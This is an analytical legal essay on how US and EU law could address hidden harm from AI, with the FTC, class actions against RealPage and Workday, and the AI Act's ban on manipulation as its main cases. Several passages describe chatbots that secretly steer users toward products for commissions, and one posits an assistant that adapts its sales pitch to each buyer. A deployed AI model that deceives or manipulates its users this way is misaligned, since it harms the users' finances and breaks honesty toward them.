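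Sayyed also objects that the draft presumes materiality. The FTC normally presumes it for express claims and for claims about central matters such as safety and performance, but has promised "special caution" with other implied claims. A company could argue that the sponsorship was not material by citing the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which learning about the promotion made little difference to whether readers kept their books. The FTC could answer that people tend to keep a book they have already picked, and that materiality depends on whether they would have taken the advice had they known beforehand. But participants in the same experiment who were warned chose sponsored books almost as often as the others, so the FTC may also need evidence about larger purchases.

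Under the 1983 statement, the Commission should also look closely before bringing a case about products that are cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because customers punish sellers who mislead them. Sayyed says that many chatbots fit this description, while accepting that some answers are harder to evaluate. The argument works for a chatbot that writes clumsy emails, but it is much weaker for steering, since a user can ask for shopping advice every day for a year and never learn that a sales commission influenced it.

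### Politics, speech and state law

The most damaging complaint about the draft is that it is one-sided. Its examples of bad objectives include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", while a footnote exempts safeguards for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed points out that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from what she asked for. He argues that the law should treat such refusals and ideological steering alike unless there is evidence that consumers expect one and not the other. The joint comment notes that xAI's changes to Grok once led it to bring up "white genocide" in answers on unrelated topics, and says that the FTC has never investigated the company over such changes.

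Selective enforcement matters more when the harm is hidden. If the FTC ignores an obvious fraud, its victims can complain to a newspaper or hire a lawyer, but users who don't know they are being steered depend on whichever cases the FTC chooses to bring.

Critics from civil liberties groups go further and say the draft would violate the First Amendment. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) compares a developer's decisions about what its model should say to a newspaper's editorial choices. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' moderation of posts as protected expression. The joint comment gives the hypothetical example of an agency that required newspapers to print a prominent disclaimer whenever they put ideology ahead of accuracy. Jindia and colleagues, writing for the media policy group Free Press, call the draft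 "classic viewpoint discrimination" and say its undefined terms would let officials target any AI tools they disliked.

The reply is that the First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising. The critics mostly agree. The ACLU wants the FTC to pursue false claims about AI products, and the joint comment accepts that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that "says its product does one thing while secretly designing it to do another". They object when the FTC judges whether an answer about history or politics is accurate. A hidden commission on kettles raises little of this difficulty, because the FTC could prove that the company took the money and did not disclose it without deciding which kettle was best. Sayyed suggests that the FTC confine itself to claims it can verify objectively, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to. Under that limit,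 the FTC could still pursue most commercial steering.

The joint comment also suggests another disclosure rule, under which companies could have to publish system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. These already exist, so publishing them would not force a company to describe its own beliefs. In the sponsored-flight experiment, a published prompt would have revealed the instruction to favour certain airlines, but not how strongly each model followed it. A company could also avoid the rule by training the preference into the model instead.

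The other dispute is about pre-emption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FTC says a state law is invalid if it requires a company to deceive consumers, and gives Colorado's as an example. According to the joint comment, the Colorado law applies from January 2027 to automated decisions in fields such as housing, jobs and lending, and excludes systems not intended for such uses. Sayyed argues there is no conflict anyway, because a company can follow the state's rules and tell its users that it does. The ACLU says judges must decide such conflicts one law at a time.

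The critics seem likely to win this argument. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected the telecoms regulator's attempt to enforce principles from a policy statement against Comcast, writing that "Policy statements are just that—statements of policy." The draft also targets state laws that require changes to a model's answers, not the state deception laws that Arizona and Florida are using against OpenAI. Arizona and Florida might even find the draft useful, because it supports the idea that a company can deceive people by hiding what its chatbot is designed to do.

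### Making companies hand over documents

The FTC can demand that a company disclose its commission agreements and an AI system's training objectives, which users cannot see. It does this by issuing a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires a company to produce documents, answer written questions or give testimony. The FTC can issue one before filing a case and without a complaint. A company may ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

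*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the demands went to OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the details, most of which come from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. The investigation concerns safety incidents, not hidden steering, but lawyers would also look for unsupported claims in the marketing materials.

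An earlier FTC demand to OpenAI was more relevant. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*, the FTC asked for every advertisement or public statement about the accuracy of OpenAI's products, and for any research on how well consumers understood them. If companies have done such research, it could supply the evidence of consumer expectations that Sayyed finds missing from the draft.

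The Commission has a second power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can order companies to file special reports for a general study, even if it does not suspect any of them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how they limited harm to users, what they told people about the risks and how they used personal information from conversations. Sayyed proposes a similar study of steering, to find out what companies promise, what consumers expect and whether the steering happens.

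In such a study, the FTC could ask each company to list every payment that affects its chatbot's recommendations, and every instruction or training objective that favours a particular seller. This would be a good way to discover hidden commissions because it wouldn't depend on a leak or a suspicious customer. It would work less well for harms that the company has never measured. The FTC could order the company to hand over existing test results or samples of conversations, but somebody would then have to analyse them.

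### Refunds after AMG Capital

For decades, the FTC got money for consumers mainly by suing in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act. That section allows a court to issue a permanent injunction (an order to stop), and judges had long read it as allowing refunds too. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about misleading payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not allow refunds, overturning an award of $1.27 billion. The House of Representatives passed a bill that year to restore the power, but the Senate did not.

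The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19, but the process is slow for an ordinary case of deception. The FTC must first win an administrative case and obtain a final order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A court might well find this of the company that took secret commissions on kettles. A company accused of deception by ideological steering would reply that the FTC's theory was new, so a reasonable person would not have known.

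Section 19 also has a time limit, which is a problem when harm stays hidden. It covers only conduct from the three years before the FTC starts its administrative case. Suppose slanted recommendations cost buyers $7 million a year, and the FTC discovers them and opens a case after five years. It could recover at most $21 million of the $35 million, and buyers would get nothing for their losses in the first two years.

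The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation once a company has broken an existing order or a formal FTC rule. Until then, a company that secretly steers its users risks little more than an order to stop, unless it agrees to pay in a settlement.

A formal rule would change this, because Section 19 allows the FTC to seek refunds for breaches of a rule without first bringing an administrative case. Sayyed wants the FTC to write a rule if it intends to bind the whole industry, because rulemaking would force it to gather evidence and hold hearings. He wants to restrain the FTC, but a rule against undisclosed commercial steering would also give consumers a better chance of getting their money back. Such a rule would probably take years to write and defend in court.

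Some existing statutes offer a quicker route. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty to settle claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent. The FTC had sued under a 2010 law on online subscriptions that allows it to seek both refunds and penalties. Customers who had joined through the disputed web pages and hardly used the service were to receive up to $51 without having to fill in a form. As in *Cyberspace.com*, the company's usage records helped to identify people who probably did not know what they had bought.

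The same law might cover some chatbot subscriptions. It requires a seller to disclose all material terms before taking a customer's billing details. In a 2021 case against the cinema subscription company MoviePass, the FTC argued that these terms include important facts about the service itself. A company that sold an "unbiased" shopping assistant for $20 a month while secretly taking commissions could owe its subscribers refunds. The law would not help people who used a free version, even if the same advice led them to overpay.

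## Class actions by renters and job applicants

A class action can go ahead even when no public enforcer is interested, and its main purpose is to compensate people. Two large American cases are testing whether it can help people who could not tell what an algorithm had done to them. Renters sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, and job applicants sued Workday, whose software helps employers sort applications. The renters have won settlements worth almost $360 million. The applicants and Workday are still arguing over whether the applicants can sue as a group.

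### What a class must show

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. The named plaintiffs must show that the class is too large for every member to join the suit individually, that its members have at least one important question in common, and that they and their lawyers can fairly represent the rest. If they want damages, they must usually also show that the common questions predominate, meaning they outweigh the questions that differ from member to member.

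Suppose a shop's scales overstate every weight by 5%. One test of the scales shows that every customer was overcharged, and the receipts show how much each of them lost. If forty assistants had guessed the weights instead, a court might have to examine each assistant's guesses separately. The Supreme Court saw a similar difficulty in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which about 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion. Local managers had used their own discretion in making these decisions, and the Court found nothing that linked them all.

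Class members also need standing, and *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how much money can depend on it. Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in 2011, but the dealer refused because his credit report flagged him as a possible match for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit agency, had compared only first and last names. A jury awarded the 8,185 people in his class about $7,300 each, or $60 million in total. TransUnion had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses during the period in question. For the other 6,332, there was no evidence that the false alert had left the company's files.

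The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that those 6,332 people had suffered no concrete injury and could recover nothing. It compared their files to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. It also said that many of them would first learn of their supposed injury when they received a cheque for it.

In that remark, the Court was discussing whether people could suffer from a risk they did not know about. The remark also describes the kettle buyer's position, but he lost money, which is a concrete injury whether or not he noticed, so he should have standing to sue for his seven dollars. Someone who ignored the chatbot and bought the cheaper kettle probably would not have standing. The Court did not decide whether a judge may certify a class that includes some uninjured people. It took up that question in 2025, then dismissed the case without answering it.

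A class can sometimes prove its members' losses with a sample. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), workers at an Iowa pork plant said that Tyson had not paid them for all the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had kept no record of that time. An expert made 744 video observations and estimated that workers spent an average of 18 minutes a day on this in the cutting departments and about 21 in the slaughter department. Another expert added these minutes to each worker's recorded hours to calculate who was owed overtime. Tyson objected that some of the 3,344 class members were quicker than average and might be owed nothing.

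The Supreme Court allowed the averages because each worker could have relied on the same study if she had sued alone. The workers did similar jobs in one plant, and their employer had failed to keep better records. The Court did not hold that samples can be used in every class action. An average would be much less informative about people who had done very different jobs.

### Rents set with shared software

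Renters allege that RealPage's software combined private data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and that the landlords who used it were in effect fixing prices together. A tenant could see that her rent had gone up, but not how the landlord had set it or what she would have paid if every landlord had set rents independently.

Private lawyers were the first to sue over RealPage's rent-pricing software, but a journalist had uncovered the problem. In October 2022 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation by Heather Vogell, who drew partly on RealPage's own marketing. One executive had told an industry audience that he thought the software was driving rents up. Renters filed the first class action within days, and others soon followed, with about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators as defendants (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly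 $360M to renters*). The District of Columbia sued about a year later, and the US Justice Department sued in August 2024.

To win at trial, the renters would have to prove that the landlords agreed to restrain competition and that the agreement raised rents. The limit on antitrust damages for indirect buyers does not apply to tenants, because they pay their landlords directly.

Economists can estimate an overcharge by comparing buildings. Suppose monthly rents rose from $1,500 to $1,650 in buildings that adopted the software, and from $1,500 to $1,620 in similar buildings that did not. The $30 difference is a first estimate of the monthly overcharge. It may be too low, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do. It may be too high if the software helped landlords notice rising demand, which is legal. Economists therefore also model what each landlord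 would charge if it were maximising only its own profit, and check whether actual rents are higher.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers used a model of this kind to estimate that anticompetitive use of pricing algorithms cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month in 2023, or $3.8 billion in total. No tenant could have estimated the harm from her own lease. The same administration was suing RealPage at the time, and a defence expert would dispute the model's assumptions.

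The landlords that have settled deny wrongdoing. Defendants have argued that the software only makes recommendations, which each landlord is free to reject. The renters reply that RealPage pressed landlords to accept its recommendations. This dispute affects class certification as well as liability, because tenants in different buildings may have little in common if their landlords often ignored the software. The judge has not had to decide the issue so far, because he approved the class for settlement purposes, which does not require finding that a single trial could handle all the renters' claims.

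### What renters and governments obtained

On 15 October 2026 the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totalling $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the renters' law firms. *America's landlords settle claim they used rent-setting algorithms to gouge consumers nationwide* (Rico, 2025) reports that Greystar, the largest American landlord, agreed to pay $50 million of this. RealPage has not settled with the renters. Strupp describes the lawsuit as settled, but a page with the same title as Hausfeld's by Robins Kaplan, another of the renters' firms, says that it continues against the remaining defendants.

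The class includes people who paid rent directly to a landlord between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025 for an apartment in a property licensed to use the software. Tenants who overpaid only before that period get nothing, probably because federal antitrust claims have a four-year time limit and the first renters sued on 18 October 2022.

Renters do not have to show that they noticed anything. They can look up their building in a list of properties on the official website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Checking a list is a better test than Apple's, which asked iPhone owners to swear that their phones had slowed down. But renters have to file a claim by 29 January 2027. Those who do nothing receive no money from these settlements and give up their right to sue the settling companies over the same conduct.

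Click2Houston's *Rented an apartment between 2018 and 2025* (2026) says that no renter is guaranteed a specific amount. If fees and costs took a third of the money and a million renters claimed, the average payment would be about $240. The whole fund is less than a tenth of what the White House estimated renters lost in 2023 alone. That estimate was not limited to the landlords that settled, and any settlement reflects the risk of losing at trial. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, the renters have probably recovered only a small part of what they lost.

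Public enforcers have collected much less. Greystar agreed to pay nine states $7 million, including roughly $483,000 for Minnesota (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison announces $7 million settlement with nation's largest landlord*, 2025). Nine attorneys general obtained another $7 million from the landlord LivCor (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company LivCor*, 2026). The District of Columbia reached settlements worth $9.3 million with two more landlords in September 2026 (Law360, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

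The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage focused on the software. RealPage will stop using competitors' private data to calculate rents and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). These changes may help future tenants more than settlement payments help past ones. The landlords in the class settlements also agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for its rent algorithms, so both the government's case and the class actions have changed conduct.

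The private settlements have also limited the states' cases. In July 2026 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and injunctions, but that the class settlements barred their claims on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The five attorneys general have appealed. States had argued that their cases were further advanced and "easier to win", according to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Continue Actions Against “RealPage Landlords,” Multistate Settles for $7 Million*.

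Landlords should not have to compensate the same tenant twice, which is a good reason for the ruling. But a tenant who never noticed the overcharge may also miss the claims deadline. If she does and the ruling stands, she will get nothing from the class settlements, and her attorney general cannot recover her loss from those landlords. A judge could reduce this problem by approving a settlement only if it automatically pays tenants whose addresses the landlords still have, or by letting the states claim for anyone the settlement does not pay.

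### Job applicants and Workday

Rejected job applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, who else applied, or whether software scored them. Derek Mobley became suspicious because he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability. Someone who had applied for three jobs would have had much less reason to suspect anything.

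One of Workday's tools extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application, and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley's age claim is one of disparate impact, so he has to identify a practice, show that applicants over 40 are at a significant disadvantage, and show that the practice caused it. He does not have to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude older people.

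In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025), Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go forward for a nationwide group. Age discrimination law uses a collective action, which people have to join individually, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who does not opt out. The members need only be "similarly situated", and at this early stage Lin relied mainly on Mobley's allegations. She reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants has one answer for the whole group, even if employers give its recommendations different weight.

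Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the notice might invite claims from hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also pointed out that the group's definition would exclude many of these people, such as applicants rejected by employers that merely used Workday to apply their own rules.

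Her approach to standing helps people with hidden injuries. Under this approach, the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants can seek an order to change the software without proving that they would otherwise have got the job. They need not have known about the disadvantage at the time. Damages are harder to get, because an applicant's qualifications may affect whether she can claim them and how much she lost.

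### How applicants could join, and what they must prove

*Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Judge Lin dealt with people who did not know whether Workday's software had affected them. Applicants first filled in an online form listing the employers they had applied to through Workday. They needed to know only that they were old enough to qualify and had used the platform. An independent administrator then checked their answers against a confidential list of employers that had used Workday's AI features. Applicants who passed this check could join the case. The lawyers would then ask employers whether the software had recommended those applicants.

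This is a sensible way to sort possible victims because they need to give only facts they are likely to know. The publicity was weaker, since Mobley's side had to pay for notices on social media and Lin did not allow notices on Workday's own platform, which the applicants had used. Joining also meant letting the employers know, which could worry someone who still hoped to work for one of them. More than 15,000 people joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That is few compared with 1.1 billion rejected applications, even allowing for people who had applied for hundreds of jobs.

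The main evidence will have to be statistical. Suppose the software assessed 10,000 applicants over 40 and 10,000 younger ones, and recommended 3,000 of the older group and 3,600 of the younger. If both groups had the same chance of being recommended, a gap of more than about 130 would arise in only one comparison in twenty, and a gap of 600 would almost never arise by luck. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such as a difference in relevant skills. The experts would need to compare people with similar qualifications who applied for similar jobs, and separate the software's effect from the employers' preferences.

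Workday hosts the applicants' data, but its contracts restrict its access to that data unless a court orders otherwise. Many applications also omit the person's age, so Judge Lin suggested estimating it from graduation years or work history. The applicants' lawyers can realistically get the evidence, but only after a long argument about access.

The case had not reached trial by early December 2026. Mobley's side had asked for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability, which would have to meet the stricter requirements of Rule 23. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group. It said it made none of the hiring decisions, two different companies had built the three tools at issue, and each employer chose whether to switch them on. It also said there was no evidence that its AI had scored the people who joined. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring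 Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Lin will hear the request to break up the group on 9 March 2027.

Workday's objections are stronger now than in 2025 because Lin will consider evidence rather than mainly allegations. If the tools work differently, she might divide the applicants into a smaller group for each tool. The applicants also face a legal risk, because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Those decisions do not bind a court in California, but the Supreme Court may eventually have to resolve the disagreement.

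### When every conversation is different

Legal scholars point out that AI can make class actions either easier or harder. When one system replaces thousands of human decisions, the people affected have more in common. If Wal-Mart had used a single algorithm to decide promotions, the women who sued it could have tested that algorithm instead of examining thousands of managers. Plaintiffs suing RealPage and Workday have a similar kind of system to test, though both companies' customers can make their own choices.

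A chatbot can make a class action harder to bring. A shop that used to show everyone the same advertisement can now have a different conversation with each customer. Many models also include some randomness, so two people who type the same question may get different answers. If liability depends on the exact words a customer read, a judge may conclude that the conversations have too little in common for one trial.

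A company might tell its shopping assistant, which earns a commission on an air purifier, to sell it with whichever argument works. The assistant could then mention asthma to an anxious parent, a discount to a bargain hunter and filter ratings to an engineer. If all three buy the purifier and later claim that the assistant gave them false facts, the court must check each conversation and may find that every sentence was true. One internal document could support all three claims if the buyers instead argue that the company hid its instruction to sell the purifier.

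The second approach would probably make certification much easier, but it would leave open what the instruction changed. The engineer might have bought the same purifier without it. An experiment might show that the instruction increased the assistant's purifier sales by 30%, but not which buyers it persuaded. *Tyson* offers some support for using such evidence, but the pork workers had done similar jobs, while these buyers received different sales pitches. The company might also have a log of every conversation, in which case the buyers could not argue that missing records forced them to rely on an average.

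The buyers could use the logs too. An expert could rerun the model on each customer's messages without the commission instruction and see what it recommended. Doing this for a million people would be far cheaper than interviewing them. But the customers might have written different messages if the model had replied differently, and the model might recommend the purifier on one run and something else on the next. The expert would therefore need several runs and a way to simulate the customers' replies, and the result would usually be a probability that the model would have recommended the purifier without the instruction.

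Paying subscribers have a simpler claim because, whatever they later bought, they could argue that they all paid for impartial advice and did not get it. Their loss would be the difference in value between an impartial assistant and a biased one, and an expert could estimate that difference with a survey.

Legislators could make these cases easier by holding developers responsible for how they train and design a model, because those decisions are the same for everyone who uses it. They could also reduce what each person has to prove about causation. A law might entitle every user to a fixed payment when a company fails to disclose a commission, or presume that the instruction influenced everyone who followed the recommendation. A court could also calculate the group's total loss and divide it among everyone who might have suffered a loss.

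Holding developers responsible makes sense when they chose the hidden aim, but it is harder to justify when a shop adds its own secret instruction to a developer's model. *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper by Goldberg and Hansen for the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that developers cannot anticipate every way others will modify or misuse their models. A law could meet much of this objection by placing liability on whichever company wrote the instruction.

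Fixed payments can far exceed the actual loss. If a million kettle buyers lost seven dollars each and the law awarded each of them $100, the company would owe $100 million for a loss of $7 million. That may be reasonable when few such schemes come to light, but it would be excessive for an honest mistake. Under *TransUnion*, a user with no concrete injury still could not collect a fixed payment in federal court, although state courts can be more permissive. Dividing the actual loss among everyone exposed would keep the total in proportion to the harm, but some money would go to people whom the chatbot had not influenced.

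### Arbitration and the cost of experts

Many consumers cannot join a class action because they have agreed to settle disputes individually before a private arbitrator. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about paying $30.22 in tax on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that federal law protected AT&T's ban on class claims, even though California's courts considered such bans unfair. Few people will arbitrate over $30, and people who have not noticed an overcharge will not contest it at all.

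In 2025 OpenAI's terms required most American consumers to arbitrate disputes individually unless they opted out within 30 days of opening an account. Such an opt-out is little use against hidden harm, because users would have to opt out before they had any reason to suspect the chatbot. Companies say arbitration is quicker and cheaper than court, which may be true for someone who already knows they have a sizable complaint.

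Lawyers can partly get around these clauses by filing thousands of individual arbitrations at once, which can leave the company owing large fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving more than 75,000 claims over its Echo speakers. But each person still has to sign up, so lawyers must first persuade people that something happened to them. Arbitration clauses do not bind public enforcers, so an attorney general has an important advantage over a class action lawyer in cases about chatbots.

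Even without an arbitration clause, a class action has to be worth a law firm's money. Suppose the kettle buyers lost $7 million in total, and proving it requires $2 million of expert work on the model and its logs. The firm pays the experts in advance. If it wins, it recovers that money and earns 30% of the award, or $2.1 million. If it loses, it loses the $2 million. With an even chance of winning, its expected gain in millions of dollars is

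$$0.5\times 2.1-0.5\times 2=0.05.$$

The firm's expected gain is $50,000 before it pays its own lawyers, so it would probably not take the case. If the law tripled the buyers' damages, as federal antitrust law does, the expected gain would rise to $2.15 million. Tripled damages may help explain why so many firms were willing to sue over rents. A legislature could also make the losing company pay the buyers' legal fees on top of the award, which would encourage such cases without multiplying the damages.

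### Who should be able to sue over AI?

Goldberg and Hansen oppose new laws that would let private lawyers sue over AI and collect penalties without showing that anyone was harmed. They want private lawyers to seek compensation for people with real injuries, and governments to enforce rules and impose fines. An attorney general can let a developer correct an honest mistake, while a lawyer who earns a share of the penalty has a reason to demand as much as possible.

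The best evidence for opponents of fixed payments comes from other laws that have them. A federal law on unwanted calls and texts lets recipients collect up to $1,500 for each one, whether or not it caused any loss. Lawyers filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. One woman filed more than 600 suits in five years over hotel websites that allegedly broke disability law, though she did not intend to stay at the hotels. Companies often settle such cases because fighting them costs more than settling. A similar rule for AI could lead to thousands of suits over small errors in disclosures that nobody read.

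Their argument is less convincing when they say that class members "had no idea they were part of a lawsuit" because they had not been injured. People can also be unaware of a violation because the company hid it. The renters would not have known they belonged in an antitrust case, yet they may have overpaid by hundreds of dollars a year. A court needs evidence about the group to distinguish a hidden injury from no injury, because the members' ignorance is consistent with both.

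Goldberg and Hansen also say that existing law gives injured people enough ways to sue, and they cite Mobley's case as an example. The case does show that an old statute can apply to new software, but Mobley sued under a law that private people can enforce without proving intent. The kettle buyer may have no law that is as easy to use. An antitrust claim requires an agreement between companies, and an ordinary fraud claim may require proof that he relied on a particular statement.

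Supporters of private suits reply that public enforcers lack the staff, and sometimes the will, to pursue every company that uses AI. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley early in his case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Even before that order, the commission had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Mobley's claim would probably have ended if he had needed the commission to sue for him.

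The rent cases also support allowing private suits, because private lawyers sued before public enforcers did and have recovered far more money. It is less clear from these cases whether that money will reach people who never suspected anything. A reasonable compromise for AI would let private lawyers sue for losses they can prove across a group, with the company paying their fees if they win, and leave penalties for harmless violations to public enforcers. That would remove much of the incentive for the suits Goldberg and Hansen describe, and a lawyer could still afford to take the kettle buyer's case.

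## Representative actions in the European Union

The EU's Representative Actions Directive governs Europe's counterpart to the class action. An approved organisation brings the case, and it doesn't need a client if it only wants to stop a practice. The directive therefore works fairly well against ongoing hidden harm, but much less well for people who have already lost something. The Dutch foundation SOMI ran into this problem when it sued the social media platform X in Germany over its tracking and profiling of users.

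### Who can sue, and for what

The EU directive on representative actions sets goals that each member country must write into its own law, and countries have had to apply those laws since June 2023. The directive covers breaches of a long list of EU laws on subjects such as advertising, data protection and online platforms. Each country approves the organisations that can sue, which the directive calls "qualified entities". To sue in another member country, an organisation must be non-profit, have worked publicly to protect consumers for at least a year, and be independent of anyone else with a financial interest in the case. Countries can set their own criteria for domestic suits.

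An organisation can ask for an injunction, compensation or both. For an injunction, it has to show that a practice breaks one of the listed laws and harms, or could harm, consumers' collective interests. It doesn't have to prove that anyone lost money, that the company acted deliberately or carelessly, or that any consumer wants the case to go ahead. For example, it could seek an injunction over slanted kettle recommendations without finding anyone who bought one of the kettles.

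Compensation goes to particular people, so somebody has to identify them. Each country decides whether consumers must join a suit (opt in) or are included unless they leave it (opt out), but people who live in another country always have to opt in. The Netherlands generally includes its own residents automatically. Germany requires consumers to enter their claims in a public register. Registration is free and carries no risk of legal costs, according to heise online's *Users can join free collective action against X for data protection violations*. But people who don't know they have a claim won't register.

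Few people register for a representative action, even when they can see what happened. In a German suit over changes to Amazon's Prime Video service, 180,306 consumers had signed up by January 2026, according to BayObLG's *Erfolglose Klage einer Verbraucherzentrale gegen Streaming-Inhalte mit neuen Werbeformaten und Qualitätseinbußen* (2026), the judgment of Bavaria's highest state court. That is only around 1% of the roughly 17 million German subscribers Amazon Prime had in 2019.

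Low registration also makes these suits hard to fund. German law bars a representative action if an outside investor has been promised more than 10% of the payout. Suppose a million Germans each lost €7 on a kettle, and 1% of them registered. The company would owe them €70,000, and an investor could earn at most €7,000, which would not pay for much expert work on a chatbot. The consumer association in the Amazon case told the court that it relied mostly on public money. Mondaq's *Mass claims in Germany* notes that the funding limits do not apply when people assign their claims to someone else who sues, but each person still has to sign up.

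Two less prominent rules help people who have not noticed that they were harmed. A company that loses a case must normally inform the affected consumers at its own expense, and a suit for an injunction stops their time limits for claiming compensation from running. The kettle buyers could therefore first learn of their loss from an injunction and still have time to claim.

### A setting behind a right-click

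In March 2026 a Bavarian consumer association won an injunction over how TikTok's website recommends videos. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and to make this option directly and easily accessible. TikTok's website had such an option, but to use it a user had to right-click on a video, choose "Manage feeds" and turn off a switch. The option was not in the account settings or in the obvious menu, which opened from three dots on the video.

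According to OLG Bamberg's *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), the association itself had missed the option and assumed in its first warning letter that the website had none. TikTok, which heise online's *Higher Regional Court of Bamberg* identifies as the defendant, replied that computer users have known about right-click menus for decades. The court sided with the association and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

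TikTok also argued that supervising very large platforms was a job for the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The court held that public supervision does not prevent consumer associations from suing. Users who cannot tell that they have been harmed therefore don't depend on one regulator's priorities. TikTok says it has appealed, according to MLex's *TikTok appeals German ruling on recommender system under EU Digital Services Act*.

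Other associations have had some success with similar suits. A list of Austrian cases on verbraucherrecht.at (2026) includes one against the company behind the shopping platform Temu, over opaque recommender systems and poor protection of minors. The association filed the suit in June 2025 and settled in March 2026. MLex's *TikTok age checks for teenagers are insufficient, Berlin Court says* (2026) reports that in December 2025 a Berlin court banned TikTok from using minors' data for personalised advertising without their parents' consent.

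The evidence in the Bamberg case was a description of how the website worked, with screenshots, which any visitor to the site could have checked. An association can't find a secret commission this way. The directive lets a court order a company to hand over evidence, but only after the association has produced what it can reasonably get by itself. In the kettle example, that might be the chatbot's answers to a few thousand test questions, showing that it favours one brand for no apparent reason.

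### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

A provision of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, added the Act to the list of laws that the directive covers. This change took effect on 2 August 2026, so consumer associations can now bring representative actions over breaches of the Act.

Only some of the Act applies so far. Its bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, companies have also had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products like machinery. None of the duties now in force requires a shopping chatbot to give impartial advice, so an association that wants to use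 the Act against steering has to rely mainly on the ban on manipulation.

The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if these techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if the company did not intend to distort anyone's behaviour.

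Suppose a company tells its chatbot to recommend the $48 kettle and conceal the commission. This is probably a deceptive technique, and the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggests that an association could also prove material distortion. Significant harm would be harder to prove, because each buyer loses only seven dollars.

The association could point out that the Act also covers harm to a "group of persons", and that the buyers lost seven million dollars between them. The company would answer that a group can't suffer significant harm if every member's loss is trivial. It could cite the preamble's reference to sufficiently important effects on people's health or finances and its exemption for common, lawful commercial practices, while the association could cite the preamble's statement that harm can accumulate over time.

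The company would probably win this argument. If small losses could be added together, any deceptive AI-written advertisement that reached enough people could expose its owner to a fine of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, which seems more than legislators intended. The association would have a better case if the chatbot had overcharged the same people on everything they bought for years, or had steered them into a risky investment.

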